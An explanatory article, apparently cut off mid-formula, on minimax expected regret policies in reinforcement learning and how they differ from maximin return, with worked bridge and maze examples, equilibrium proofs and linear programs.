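# Minimax expected regret policies in reinforcement learning, and how they differ from policies that maximise the lowest expected return

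## Choosing one policy for many possible environments

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it reward. Much of this learning happens in simulation, and no simulation exactly matches the situation the agent will meet afterwards. A common remedy is to train on many variants of the environment and look for one policy, or rule for choosing actions, that does acceptably in all of them, which can be defined in several ways. A minimax expected regret policy keeps its largest expected regret in any of the environments as small as possible, where regret is how much less reward it collects than the best policy for that environment would. A maximin expected return policy keeps its lowest average total reward in any of the environments as high as possible. The two objectives lead to the same behaviour on some problems but to nearly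 opposite behaviour on others, including very simple ones.

### Levels, policies and returns

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mouse searching for cheese in a maze where a designer can move both the walls and the cheese. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents in a similar maze, a grid in which the obstacles, the goal and the agent's starting point can all change.

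A level, written θ, is one maze with fixed positions for the walls, the cheese and the mouse's starting point. On a ten-by-ten grid with the mouse and the cheese already placed, each of the other 98 cells either holds a wall or doesn't. That makes about 3 × 10²⁹ possible levels, so a training run can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation (at this junction, left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1). Its expected return on a level is the average discounted reward it earns there:

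V(π;θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive time steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average, E, is taken over the starting state, the policy's random choices, and any randomness in how the maze responds. If the cheese is worth 1 and γ is 0.99, a mouse earns about 0.82 if its reward is discounted for 20 steps, about 0.61 if it is discounted for 50, and 0 if it never finds the cheese.

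A level distribution Λ assigns a probability to every level. The return of a policy π under Λ, written V(π;Λ), is the average of its returns on the levels, weighted by those probabilities.

An underspecified Markov decision process describes the possible environments formally. An ordinary Markov decision process describes one task by listing the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. ("Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action.) The underspecified version leaves some parameters blank, and each way of filling them in gives one ordinary process, or level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave blank the parameters that set the starting state and the probabilities of moving between states. They keep the reward function separate because they want to compare different goals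 in the same maze. Dennis and colleagues also let the parameters change at every time step. In their experiment with a simulated hopping robot, the parameters are extra torques on the robot's joints, so a level is a whole sequence of torques.

The two papers also differ in whether the policy observes the level, which matters later. In the main definitions of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the policy takes the level itself as an input, as if the mouse carried a complete map. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the agent sees only a patch of the grid around itself, so the level is hidden, at least at the start. The agent has a memory and can piece together some of the layout as it moves. A policy that observes the level can behave differently on different levels without doing worse on any of them. When the level is hidden, the policy must behave the same way on every level that has looked the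 same so far.

### Three rules for an unknown level

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that must learn in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin. Its designers can describe the arrangements of objects that might occur, but they may have no idea which ones are typical. Decision theorists call this a decision under ignorance, meaning that the chooser knows the possibilities but not their probabilities. The subject is much older than reinforcement learning. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared rules for making such decisions by the axioms they satisfy.

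Laplace's principle of insufficient reason is to treat every level as equally likely and choose the policy with the highest average return. The maximin principle, which Wald proposed in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), is to choose the policy with the highest minimum expected return over all levels. Savage's minimax regret rule (1951) is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret over all levels.

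The usual objective in reinforcement learning is to maximise average return under one fixed distribution over levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this objective maximum expected value (MEV). Laplace's rule is the special case in which all levels have equal weight, and a designer who knows more about the levels can choose better weights.

The terms "minimax" and "minimax regret" are easy to confuse, but they refer to different objectives. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* points out that maximin and minimax are the same idea with the sign flipped, because maximising the smallest gain is the same as minimising the largest loss. Many reinforcement learning papers therefore use "minimax" for Wald's rule, applied to return, and "minimax regret" for Savage's.

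Dennis and colleagues applied these rules to the problem of choosing which levels a simulator should generate while an agent is learning, which they named unsupervised environment design. They matched each rule to a way of solving it. Domain randomisation, which draws levels uniformly at random, corresponds to Laplace's rule. Training against a minimax adversary, a program that learns to build levels on which the current policy earns as little as possible, corresponds to Wald's. For Savage's rule they introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which trains a second agent on the same levels and rewards the level-building program for the difference between the second agent's return and the first's, used as an estimate of regret.

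The correspondence extends well beyond these three pairs. Suppose each policy has its own level distribution and is ranked by its average return on that distribution. Dennis and colleagues prove that, for deterministic policies in a finite environment, a ranking can be written in this form exactly when it meets two conditions. First, it must respect total domination, which means that a policy ranks above another if its worst return beats the other's best. Second, any two policies that earn the same constant return on every level must rank equally.

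The proof starts with the lowest-ranked policy and works up. The choice of distribution over environments can put a policy's average return anywhere between its lowest and highest returns, so the proof gives each policy an average slightly above that of the policy below. Ties aside, this fails only if a policy's highest return is lower than the lowest return of some policy ranked beneath it, which the total domination condition rules out. The conditions are very weak, and Dennis and colleagues know of no seriously considered rule that breaks the first. The theorem therefore shows how broad the framework is, but gives no reason to prefer Savage's rule to Wald's, or either of them to Laplace's.

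### Games and equilibrium

Wald took the maximin idea from John von Neumann's game theory. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* describes how Wald treated uncertainty as a player, Nature, who works against the decision maker. This opponent is only a device for finding worst cases, and both the return objective and the regret objective use it.

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. A player can choose a single move or play a mixed strategy, which means choosing a move at random with a set probability for each.

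Suppose one player throws rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this, paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round, rock earns 0, and scissors earns −0.4. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. But if the second player now throws paper every time, the first does best to switch to scissors, then the second to rock, and so on. The players stop having a reason to switch only when both choose each move with probability one third. Every reply then earns 0, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it as the game's only equilibrium.

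Mixed strategies also remove the disadvantage of going first. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who must announce a move in advance loses 1 every time to an opponent who hears it. If the player announces only probabilities, choosing each move with probability one third guarantees an average of 0 whatever the opponent does. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the best average a player can guarantee is the same whether they reveal their mixed strategy first or learn the opponent's first. In 1950, Nash extended the idea of mutual best response to games with more players and without the zero-sum condition. Equilibria are hard to compute in general, but Murphy notes that linear programming is enough in the two-player zero-sum case.

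Choosing a policy can be modelled as a game between the agent, whose strategy is a policy π, and an adversary, whose pure strategies are levels and whose mixed strategies are distributions Λ over levels. The adversary tries to minimise the agent's return in one version of the game and to maximise its regret in the other. In the return game, finding the agent's best response to a fixed Λ is ordinary reinforcement learning on that distribution.

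### Other meanings of regret

The word "regret" has at least two other technical uses, all related. Dennis and colleagues trace the idea from Savage's rule through work on sequential decisions to the modern study of bandits, problems of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs.

In that literature, and in online learning more widely, regret is a running total. A learner's regret after T rounds is the difference between what the best single choice, picked with hindsight, would have earned over those rounds and what the learner earned. Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors threw rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice. Always throwing paper would have won six rounds and lost two, for a score of 4, so a player who scored 1 has a regret of 3. Theorists usually want to know how fast the total grows. For a task with finitely many states and actions, Murphy gives the smallest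 achievable worst-case regret as growing like √(HSAT), apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps.

The hindsight comparison is flawed when the opponent adapts. It assumes that the opponent would have made the same ten moves against someone who always played paper, when any attentive opponent would have switched to scissors. Policy regret instead compares what the learner earned with what a fixed policy would have earned, given how the opponent would have reacted to that policy. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, sums this regret over T episodes against opponents who respond to the learner's most recent policies, and proves that a suitable algorithm limits the growth of this total to roughly √T if the opponent's memory is limited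 and its responses vary smoothly.

Both quantities count the mistakes a learner makes while learning, whereas the regret in "minimax expected regret policy" is that of one fixed policy on one level. An agent that did badly in a million training mazes has no regret on the next maze if its final policy is the best possible there. Some formulas make the difference hard to see. Murphy also writes down a policy that minimises the largest regret over a class of possible environments, which looks just like Savage's rule, but the regret in it is the total that builds up as the learner explores.

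### A bridge that may be down

A much smaller environment than the maze is enough to work through the two objectives by hand. An agent stands on a riverbank and has a single decision to make, to cross the bridge or to stay. There are two levels. In level A the bridge is up, meaning that it stands and is safe to cross, and in level B it has come down. The expected returns, which are invented, are these:

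| | Level A (bridge up) | Level B (bridge down) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1.0 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The agent's return in level B is at most 0.1, which is less than the lowest return it can get in level A.

If the agent observes the level, its policy can set the probability of crossing independently for A and for B. If it can't tell A from B before it acts, its policy is a single probability of crossing that applies to both.

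## What regret on a level is, and what a minimax expected regret policy minimises

When the bridge is up, the best the agent can do is cross, for an expected return of 1.0. An agent that stays earns 0.2 and so falls 0.8 short. When the bridge is down, the best choice is to stay and earn 0.1, and an agent that tries to cross falls short by that 0.1. These shortfalls are the expected regrets of the two choices. In symbols, the expected regret of a policy π on a level θ is

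G(π;θ) = [max over π′ of V(π′;θ)] − V(π;θ)

In words, the regret of policy pi on level theta is the highest expected return that any policy pi-prime earns on theta, minus the expected return that pi earns on theta. The prime only distinguishes the policies being compared from the one being evaluated. The policy that reaches the maximum is the comparator. Each level has its own comparator, which crosses on level A and stays on level B.

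| | Regret on level A (bridge up) | Regret on level B (bridge down) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stay | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

If the level is hidden and the agent can't randomise, its only policies are the two in these rows. Crossing has the smaller maximum regret, 0.1 against 0.8, so it is the minimax regret choice. An agent that can randomise can lower its maximum expected regret slightly below 0.1 by staying with a small probability. If the agent observes the level, it can cross on A and stay on B, with no regret on either.

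Regret is never negative, because π is itself one of the policies in the comparison, and it is zero exactly when π is optimal for the level. In the maze example with a discount factor of 0.99, if the shortest route to the cheese takes 20 steps and the mouse takes 50, it earns about 0.61 out of a possible 0.82, so its regret is about 0.21. A low return produces regret only if some other policy would have earned more on the same level. If walls seal off the cheese, for example, every policy earns 0 and has zero regret.

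### What the word "expected" covers

Both terms in the definition are averages over chance events within the level, so regret doesn't depend on how a particular run turned out. Suppose a maze has two doors. The left door has cheese worth 1 behind it with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, and the right door always has cheese worth 0.5. The policy of going left earns 0.6 on average and has zero regret, even on runs where the mouse finds nothing. The policy of going right has a regret of 0.1, even on runs where the left door would have been empty. In everyday speech, regret usually does depend on the outcome, since a person who loses a sensible bet often wishes they hadn't made it.

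Murphy also defines a policy's regret as a difference of expected returns. The comparison policy is usually called "the best policy in hindsight", and Murphy explains that over enough runs this is the optimal policy for the true environment, rather than the luckiest choice. Murphy mentions a different version in which an adversary picks the sequence of states directly and the maximum is taken over individual sequences, so bad luck is not averaged out.

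A designer therefore has to decide what belongs to the level and what is chance within it. The two bridge levels could instead be a single level in which the bridge is up half the time. Crossing would then earn 0.5 on average and staying 0.15, so crossing would have zero regret, even in episodes where the bridge is down. If the bridge were up only one time in twenty, crossing would earn 0.05 and staying 0.105, so staying would have zero regret. Probabilities within a level affect its regret, but the minimax objective doesn't weight levels by their probability, so how often the bridge is up stops mattering once "up" and "down" are separate levels.

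In Dennis and colleagues' hopping-robot experiment, each sequence of torques is its own level, so regret is measured against the policy that does best on that exact sequence. If the torques were treated as random noise within one level, regret would be measured against the policy that does best on average over the noise, which is usually a weaker standard.

### From single levels to level distributions

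Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend regret to a level distribution Λ by averaging:

G(π;Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) G(π;θ)

The sum runs over all levels, and Λ(θ) is the probability of level θ. The regret on each level is calculated first, using that level's own comparator, and only then averaged.

An adversary that wants the policy to have as much regret as possible gains nothing by mixing levels once it knows the policy. Suppose the agent always crosses and the adversary chooses level B with probability q. The average regret is 0.1q, which is largest when q is 1. The same holds for any policy, because expected regret is linear in the distribution: a weighted average of the regrets can't exceed the largest of them, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst level reaches it. So for any policy π,

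max over Λ of G(π;Λ) = max over θ of G(π;θ)

Abdel Sadek and colleagues take the maximum over distributions of levels and call the objective minimax expected regret (MMER). Dennis and colleagues, and Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, take it over single levels and call the objective minimax regret (MMR). The two maxima are equal for every policy, so the same policies minimise both. Mixing levels does help an adversary that has to commit before the agent chooses a policy, so the distributions are worth keeping in the notation.

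### Exact and approximate minimax expected regret policies

Let M be the smallest largest regret that any allowed policy can achieve:

M = min over π of [max over Λ of G(π;Λ)]

An exact MMER policy is one whose largest regret equals M. Real training stops after a finite amount of computation and rarely ends on an exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also define an approximate version. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, π is an ε-approximate MMER policy if

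max over Λ of G(π;Λ) ≤ M + ε

When ε = 0, this is the exact definition. The tolerance is added to M, so the policy's regret may be as high as M + ε. In the hidden version of the bridge without coin tosses, M is 0.1. Only crossing qualifies when ε is 0.05, but staying also qualifies once ε reaches 0.7.

This definition lets the agent's policy be approximate but still assumes a perfect adversary, one that finds the true worst case for each policy. That is optimistic in a search over 3 × 10²⁹ mazes, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an adversary whose reply to each policy may fall short of the worst regret by up to η. Suppose a policy comes within ε of the lowest regret that any policy achieves against this weaker adversary. That lowest regret is at most M, because the weaker adversary never finds more regret than the perfect one. The regret it finds for our policy is therefore at most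 M + ε. The policy's true worst regret is at most η higher, so it is at most M + ε + η, and the policy is an (ε + η)-approximate MMER policy in the original sense.

There can be many exact MMER policies. They all have the same largest regret but may differ a good deal on the other levels. Beukman and colleagues point out that the objective alone gives no way to choose between them.

### Which policies may serve as the comparator

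The highest return that any policy earns on a level depends on which policies are considered. The main definition used by Abdel Sadek and colleagues includes all policies that take the level as an input. Under this definition, an agent that sees only a patch of the maze could have regret for failing to do things that no agent with the same limited view could do.

They also give a version for agents with limits. It starts from a restricted set of policies, Φ, and draws both the agent's policy and the comparator from it:

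G_Φ(π;θ) = [max over π′ in Φ of V(π′;θ)] − V(π;θ)

For a hidden level, Φ contains only policies that act the same way in situations the agent can't tell apart. Beukman and colleagues impose a similar restriction by defining every policy as a function of the agent's past observations and actions.

This only partly puts the comparator and the agent on an equal footing. "Always cross" is optimal on level A and "always stay" is optimal on level B, and both belong to Φ because neither requires seeing the bridge. The comparator doesn't have to observe the level, because the maximum is taken after the level is fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe such policies as ones that assume they are in the appropriate level. Hiding the level therefore changes which policies the agent has available, but not the regret table for the bridge.

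The restriction does make a difference when part of the level is hidden. Suppose that in one level the cheese is behind one of two closed doors, at random each time, and the mouse may open only one. A policy that could see through doors would earn 1, and any other policy earns 0.5 on average. If the comparator can see through doors, every mouse that can't has a regret of at least 0.5. If the comparator sees only what the mouse sees, opening either door has zero regret, and regret is then a more sensible measure of how well the mouse chose.

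The comparator doesn't have to be a best policy. The second agent in PAIRED, for example, gives the true regret only if it is optimal on the level. If it stays on level A while the first agent crosses, the difference in returns is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, although the true regret is 0. Dennis and colleagues also cite work by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) that measures regret against a safe baseline policy, where a negative value means an improvement on the baseline. Training methods often use substitutes like the second agent because, as Beukman and colleagues note, the best policy for each level is generally unavailable.

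### When the policy observes the level

If the policy observes the level, a single policy can be optimal on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this by construction. For each level θ, they pick a policy that is optimal on θ. They then define a combined policy π* that observes the level and acts as the policy picked for that level would. The return of π* on a level depends only on how it acts on that level, so π* gets the best possible return on every level.

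The combined policy has zero regret on every level, and no policy can have less, so M = 0. The exact MMER policies are then those that are optimal on every level, and the ε-approximate ones are those within ε of optimal on every level.

The same construction simplifies the average regret under a distribution. Compare two quantities:

- the highest average return that one policy can earn under Λ, which is max over π′ of V(π′;Λ)
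- the average, under Λ, of the best return on each level taken alone

The highest average return for one policy can never exceed the average of the separate bests, because no policy beats a level's best return on that level. This much is true for hidden levels as well. When the policy observes the level, π* earns the best return on every level, so the two quantities are equal. Subtracting V(π;Λ) from both gives

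G(π;Λ) = [max over π′ of V(π′;Λ)] − V(π;Λ)

A policy's average regret is therefore the difference between its expected return and that of the best policy for the mixture. Suppose the two bridge levels are equally likely and the agent observes which level it is in. The best policy earns 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 on average. A policy that always crosses earns 0.5, which is 0.05 less. Averaging its regret on the two levels gives the same number, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

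When the level is hidden, average regret no longer equals the shortfall from the best available policy. No policy then earns more than 0.5 on the same mixture, so crossing has no shortfall, but its average regret is 0.05, which is the irreducible regret of the mixture.

A policy can observe the level without receiving θ as a separate input. In one of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze environments, the agent observes a grid that marks every wall, the mouse and the cheese, which fully describes the level. A policy can also sometimes avoid regret when the level is hidden at the start. If the agent on the riverbank could look at the bridge first without reducing its return, it could again cross on A and stay on B.

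The proof shows only that a zero-regret policy exists among all possible policies. A written list of π*'s instructions would need a separate entry for each of the 3 × 10²⁹ ten-by-ten mazes. A neural network has a limited number of parameters to handle them all, so it may be unable to represent any policy that is optimal in every maze. The policies it can represent form another restricted set Φ, and the lowest maximum regret within that set may be above zero even though the agent sees the whole maze.

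### How rewards compare across levels

Minimising the largest regret means comparing losses on different levels, so the scale of the rewards matters. Adding the same amount to every policy's return on a level doesn't change the regrets there, because the amount cancels in the subtraction. (Adding a constant to the reward at each time step can change them if some policies finish sooner than others.) Multiplying the returns on a level multiplies the regrets there by the same factor. If the returns on level B were multiplied by more than 8, staying would become the better choice for an agent that can't see the bridge. With a factor of 20, for example, crossing would have a regret of 2 on that level, while the largest regret of staying would be 0.8.

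Some of the results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume normalised goals, meaning that returns always lie between 0 and 1. Regret then also lies between 0 and 1, but levels can still carry different weights. The bridge example is already normalised, yet an agent can lose at most 0.1 on level B. One could instead measure regret as a fraction of the best return on each level. Staying on A would then lose 80% and crossing on B would lose 100%, so the choice when the level is hidden would change from crossing to staying. Neither scale is correct in general. If the returns measure what the designer cares about in the same units on every level, dividing by each level's best return discards the information that level B matters less.

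Discounting also affects how regrets compare across levels. In a maze where the cheese is 50 steps away, a mouse that never finds it has a regret of about 0.61. In a maze where the cheese is 5 steps away, a mouse that takes 110 steps to reach it has a regret of about 0.62. The slow success therefore counts as slightly worse than the complete failure under this objective. One theorem of Dennis and colleagues, about policies that succeed wherever success is possible, excludes such cases by assuming that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than either the spread of rewards among successes or the spread among failures.

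In an example from Beukman and colleagues, the scale of the rewards determines which levels a regret-maximising adversary chooses. Some levels are T-shaped mazes where the agent can't see which arm holds the goal, and the reward is 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. An agent that picks an arm at random averages 0, so its regret is 1. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret there is at most 0.9, and the adversary chooses the T-mazes. If the wrong arm gave 0 instead of −1, picking at random would have a regret of only 0.5, and the adversary would instead choose any ordinary maze that the agent still fails to solve.

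## Why an equilibrium between agent and adversary gives a minimax expected regret policy

In the zero-sum regret game, the agent tries to make the expected regret G(π;Λ) low and the adversary tries to make it high, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. If a policy and a level distribution form a Nash equilibrium of this game, the policy is an exact MMER policy. A designer can therefore look for one by letting two learners compete, without computing every policy's largest regret. This result helps only if an equilibrium exists, and some very simple problems have none.

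### How each player responds to the other

Suppose the adversary has settled on a distribution Λ. The average regret of a policy then splits into two parts:

G(π;Λ) = Σ Λ(θ) [max over π′ of V(π′;θ)] − V(π;Λ)

The sum is the comparators' average return, which depends on the levels and how often each occurs, but not on π. The agent therefore minimises its average regret by maximising its own average return, V(π;Λ). This is ordinary reinforcement learning on levels drawn from Λ, and it doesn't require knowing the comparators' returns. If the two bridge levels are equally likely, for example, crossing has both the higher average return and the lower average regret.

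The adversary needs to know the comparators' returns, because changing Λ changes their average as well as the agent's. If the agent always stays, the adversary should choose level A, where the agent earns 0.2 but could have earned 1.0. An adversary that minimised the agent's return would choose level B instead.

### The proof

Let π* and Λ* be a policy and a level distribution in equilibrium, and let M again be the smallest largest regret that any allowed policy can achieve. The adversary can't gain by moving away from Λ*, so no distribution gives π* more regret than Λ* does:

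max over Λ of G(π*;Λ) = G(π*;Λ*)

The agent can't gain by moving away from π* either, so no policy has less regret under Λ*:

G(π*;Λ*) = min over π of G(π;Λ*)

Now take any policy at all. Its regret under Λ* is at most its largest regret over all distributions, since Λ* is one of those distributions. Choosing the policy with the smallest largest regret shows that some policy has a regret of at most M under Λ*, and so

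min over π of G(π;Λ*) ≤ M

Together, the three lines imply that the largest regret of π* is at most M. By the definition of M, it can't be less, so it equals M, and π* is an exact MMER policy.

The proof uses only the definitions of an equilibrium and of M. It doesn't use von Neumann's minimax theorem, and it holds whether or not the level is hidden, the number of levels is finite, or the policies can randomise. The minimax theorem is used separately to establish whether an equilibrium exists and whether every MMER policy belongs to one.

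The third line of the proof must be an equality, because its left side equals the largest regret of π*, which is M. So every policy has an average regret of at least M under Λ*. An adversary that announced Λ* in advance would therefore do as well as one that chose after seeing the agent's policy.

The proof requires both the agent and the adversary to play best responses. Suppose the agent observes the level and the adversary always chooses A. A policy that crosses on both levels is then a best response, because its behaviour on B doesn't affect its regret. But the adversary could raise the regret from 0 to 0.1 by switching to B, so this pair is not an equilibrium. When the level is observed, M is 0, so an equilibrium policy must be optimal on every level, including those the adversary never chooses.

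### Solving the bridge example when the level is hidden

Let p be the agent's probability of crossing. Its regret is 0.8(1 − p) on level A, because it loses 0.8 each time it stays, and 0.1p on level B, because it loses 0.1 each time it crosses. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

0.8(1 − p) = 0.1p, which gives p = 8/9

The agent crosses eight times out of nine, and its regret is 4/45, or about 0.089, on both levels. This is slightly lower than the 0.1 it gets by always crossing.

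The adversary's half of the equilibrium comes from a similar equation. Suppose the adversary plays A with probability a. Crossing then has an average regret of 0.1(1 − a) and staying has an average regret of 0.8a. Both equal 4/45 when a = 1/9. The agent could get its average regret below 4/45 by always crossing if A were more likely than this, or by always staying if A were less likely.

The adversary plays B eight ninths of the time, even though the agent can lose little there. If it played A more often, the agent would always cross. To keep the agent from settling on one action, the adversary has to offset the large loss on A by playing A rarely.

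| Policy | Regret on A | Regret on B | Largest regret | Average regret when A has probability 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4/45 |
| Cross with probability 8/9 | 4/45 | 4/45 | 4/45 | 4/45 |
| Always stay | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 4/45 |

As the last column shows, every policy in the table is a best response to the adversary's distribution, but only one is an MMER policy. A designer who found Λ* and then trained a fresh agent on it by ordinary reinforcement learning could end up with any of the three, including the one that always stays and has a regret of 0.8 when the bridge is up. The MMER policy, p = 8/9, is the only one for which the adversary cannot increase expected regret by changing its distribution.

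Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) give the same warning in general terms in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the best response to the worst distribution has an average regret of exactly M under that distribution, but stress that this doesn't make it a minimax policy. In one experiment, they used two randomly generated environments and episodes of five steps, short enough to compute everything exactly. The worst distribution had two best responses, and each did better than the other when the distribution shifted towards one of the environments. The minimax policy was a mixture of these two policies and had the same regret in both environments.

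### Larger tables

With two policies and two levels, it is enough to set two expressions equal. For a larger table of regrets, a linear program does the same work. Number the deterministic policies π₁, π₂ and so on, and let xᵢ be the probability with which the agent uses πᵢ. Let t be an upper limit on the agent's regret. The program is:

- minimise t
- such that Σ xᵢ G(πᵢ;θ) ≤ t for every level θ
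- and the xᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1

Each level contributes one constraint, which keeps the mixture's average regret on that level to t or less. The smallest possible t is M.

Suppose, for example, that a mouse faces three closed doors and may open only one. There are three levels, one for each door that could have cheese behind it, and the mouse can't tell them apart. The cheese is worth 1 behind the first or second door but only 0.8 behind the third. If the mouse opens the three doors with probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, the constraints are

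1 − x₁ ≤ t, 1 − x₂ ≤ t, 0.8(1 − x₃) ≤ t

The solution is to open the first two doors with probability 5/13 each and the third with probability 3/13. The regret is then 8/13, or about 0.615, on every level.

The adversary solves its own linear program, choosing a probability for each level to make the smallest average regret of any policy as large as possible. Here it puts the cheese behind the first and second doors with probability 4/13 each and behind the third with probability 5/13. Whichever door the mouse opens, its average regret is again 8/13. As on the bridge, the adversary favours the level where the agent can lose the least return.

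If the cheese behind the third door were worth only 0.4, the mouse would open each of the first two doors half the time and never open the third. Its regret would be 0.5 on the first two levels and 0.4 on the last, so the last constraint would be slack and the adversary would never play that level. Similarly, in the mazes that Beukman and colleagues describe, the adversary plays each of the two T-shaped mazes half the time and never plays the ordinary ones.

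Linear programs are easy to solve at this size, but the table soon becomes too large to write down. If a mouse on a ten-by-ten grid follows one fixed move for each of the 99 cells without the cheese, it has 4⁹⁹ possible policies, about 4 × 10⁵⁹. The table needs a row for each policy and a column for each of the 3 × 10²⁹ mazes. There are far more policies if the mouse can also remember where it has been. Reinforcement learning therefore searches for the equilibrium by training the two players, with no guarantee of reaching it.

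### Policies that are only close to equilibrium

A similar result holds for approximate equilibria. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a policy π and a level distribution Λ an (ε,δ)-equilibrium if the agent could lower its regret by at most ε by changing only its policy, and the adversary could raise that regret by at most δ by changing only its distribution. When ε and δ are both zero, this is an ordinary equilibrium.

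They prove that the policy in an (ε,δ)-equilibrium is an (ε + δ)-approximate MMER policy. The argument follows the exact proof, with a little slack in the first two steps:

- The largest regret of π is at most G(π;Λ) + δ, because the adversary can't gain more than δ.
- G(π;Λ) is at most the smallest regret of any policy under Λ, plus ε, because the agent can't gain more than ε.
- The smallest regret of any policy under Λ is at most M, as before.

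The largest regret of π is therefore at most M + ε + δ.

The bridge example shows that this bound can't be improved in general. If the agent always crosses and the adversary plays A one time in nine, the agent can't gain by changing its policy, so ε = 0. The adversary could raise the regret from 4/45 to 0.1 by playing only B, so δ = 1/90. The largest regret of always crossing is 0.1, which exceeds M by exactly 1/90.

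The sum of the two tolerances, ε + δ, is the largest regret of π minus the smallest regret that any policy can have under Λ, because G(π;Λ) cancels. M lies between these two regrets, however the policy and the level distribution were found. For example, suppose a designer knows only that always crossing has a largest regret of 0.1, and that no policy has a regret below 0.05 when the two levels are equally likely. Then M lies between 0.05 and 0.1, so the largest regret of always crossing is at most 0.05 above the lowest achievable. For a large set of mazes, neither bound is easy to calculate exactly.

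Conversely, in the finite environments with observed levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider, every ε-approximate MMER policy forms an (ε,ε)-equilibrium with some level distribution. With ε = 0, every exact MMER policy is part of an exact equilibrium, so a search restricted to equilibria misses none of them. The proof pairs the policy with the distribution that guarantees the adversary the most regret, and it needs a minimax theorem to show that the two players' guarantees are equal.

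### When an equilibrium exists

If the policy observes the level, the zero-regret policy forms an equilibrium with any level distribution, because the agent can't reduce its regret below zero and the adversary can't find a level where the regret is positive. Whether an equilibrium exists is in doubt only when the level is hidden or the set of allowed policies is limited in some other way.

One such limit is a ban on randomising. If the agent at the hidden bridge must either always cross or always stay, the best it can do is a largest regret of 0.1. The adversary, moving first, can guarantee only 4/45, by playing A one time in nine. No pair of choices is stable. If the agent crosses, the adversary plays B, so the agent prefers to stay, so the adversary plays A, and the agent goes back to crossing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the difference between the two guarantees the minimax gap:

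Δ = M − max over Λ of [min over π of G(π;Λ)]

The gap here is 0.1 − 4/45 = 1/90. The gap is never negative, because moving second can't make a player worse off, and an equilibrium can exist only if the gap is zero.

Allowing the agent to randomise doesn't always close the gap. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at each of two identical junctions. In one level it finds cheese worth 1 only if it goes left both times, and in the other only if it goes right both times. The mouse can't tell which level it is in and has no memory, so it turns left with the same probability p at each junction. It finds the cheese with probability p² in the first level and (1 − p)² in the second. The comparators earn 1 by always turning left in the first level and always turning right in the second.

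The larger of the two regrets, 1 − p² and 1 − (1 − p)², is smallest when p is one half, where it equals 0.75, so M is 0.75. If the adversary plays each level half the time, a mouse that always turns left finds the cheese half the time, and its average regret is 0.5. If the adversary favours one level, the mouse can get a lower average regret by always turning the way that level requires. The most regret the adversary can guarantee is therefore 0.5. This is 0.25 less than M, so the game has no equilibrium.

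The exact MMER policy in this problem is to toss a coin at each junction, but that isn't a best response to any level distribution, because the mouse would always do better by turning the same way every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on levels from an adversary would therefore keep pulling the agent away from the MMER policy, even if it started there.

The two coin tosses are independent, so half the time the mouse turns once each way and is sure to fail. Showing it which junction it has reached doesn't help, because it still can't match its second turn to its first. But if the mouse can remember its first turn, it can choose that turn at random and then repeat it. It then goes left-left half the time and right-right half the time, and its regret is 0.5 on each level. The adversary can still guarantee 0.5 by playing each level half the time, so the gap is gone and the two strategies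 form an equilibrium.

Von Neumann's theorem applies to players who choose at random among complete strategies. For an agent, that means drawing one deterministic policy at the start and following it to the end, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning usually randomises at each step. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, point out that the two are equivalent if the agent has memory. Any random choice among deterministic policies has the same effect as a single policy that randomises at each step, provided that its action probabilities can depend on the full history. One way to build such a policy is to make the random draws in advance and treat the results as part of what the agent knows. So if the number of deterministic policies is finite, some randomised policy with memory achieves the value of the game.

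Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same equivalence to prove a minimax theorem for regret in Markov decision processes. They assume finitely many levels, states and actions, a known reward function, and episodes of a fixed finite length. The policy doesn't observe the level but can randomise and can use its whole history. If xᵢ is the probability of following deterministic policy πᵢ, the average regret is

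Σ Σ xᵢ Λ(θ) G(πᵢ;θ)

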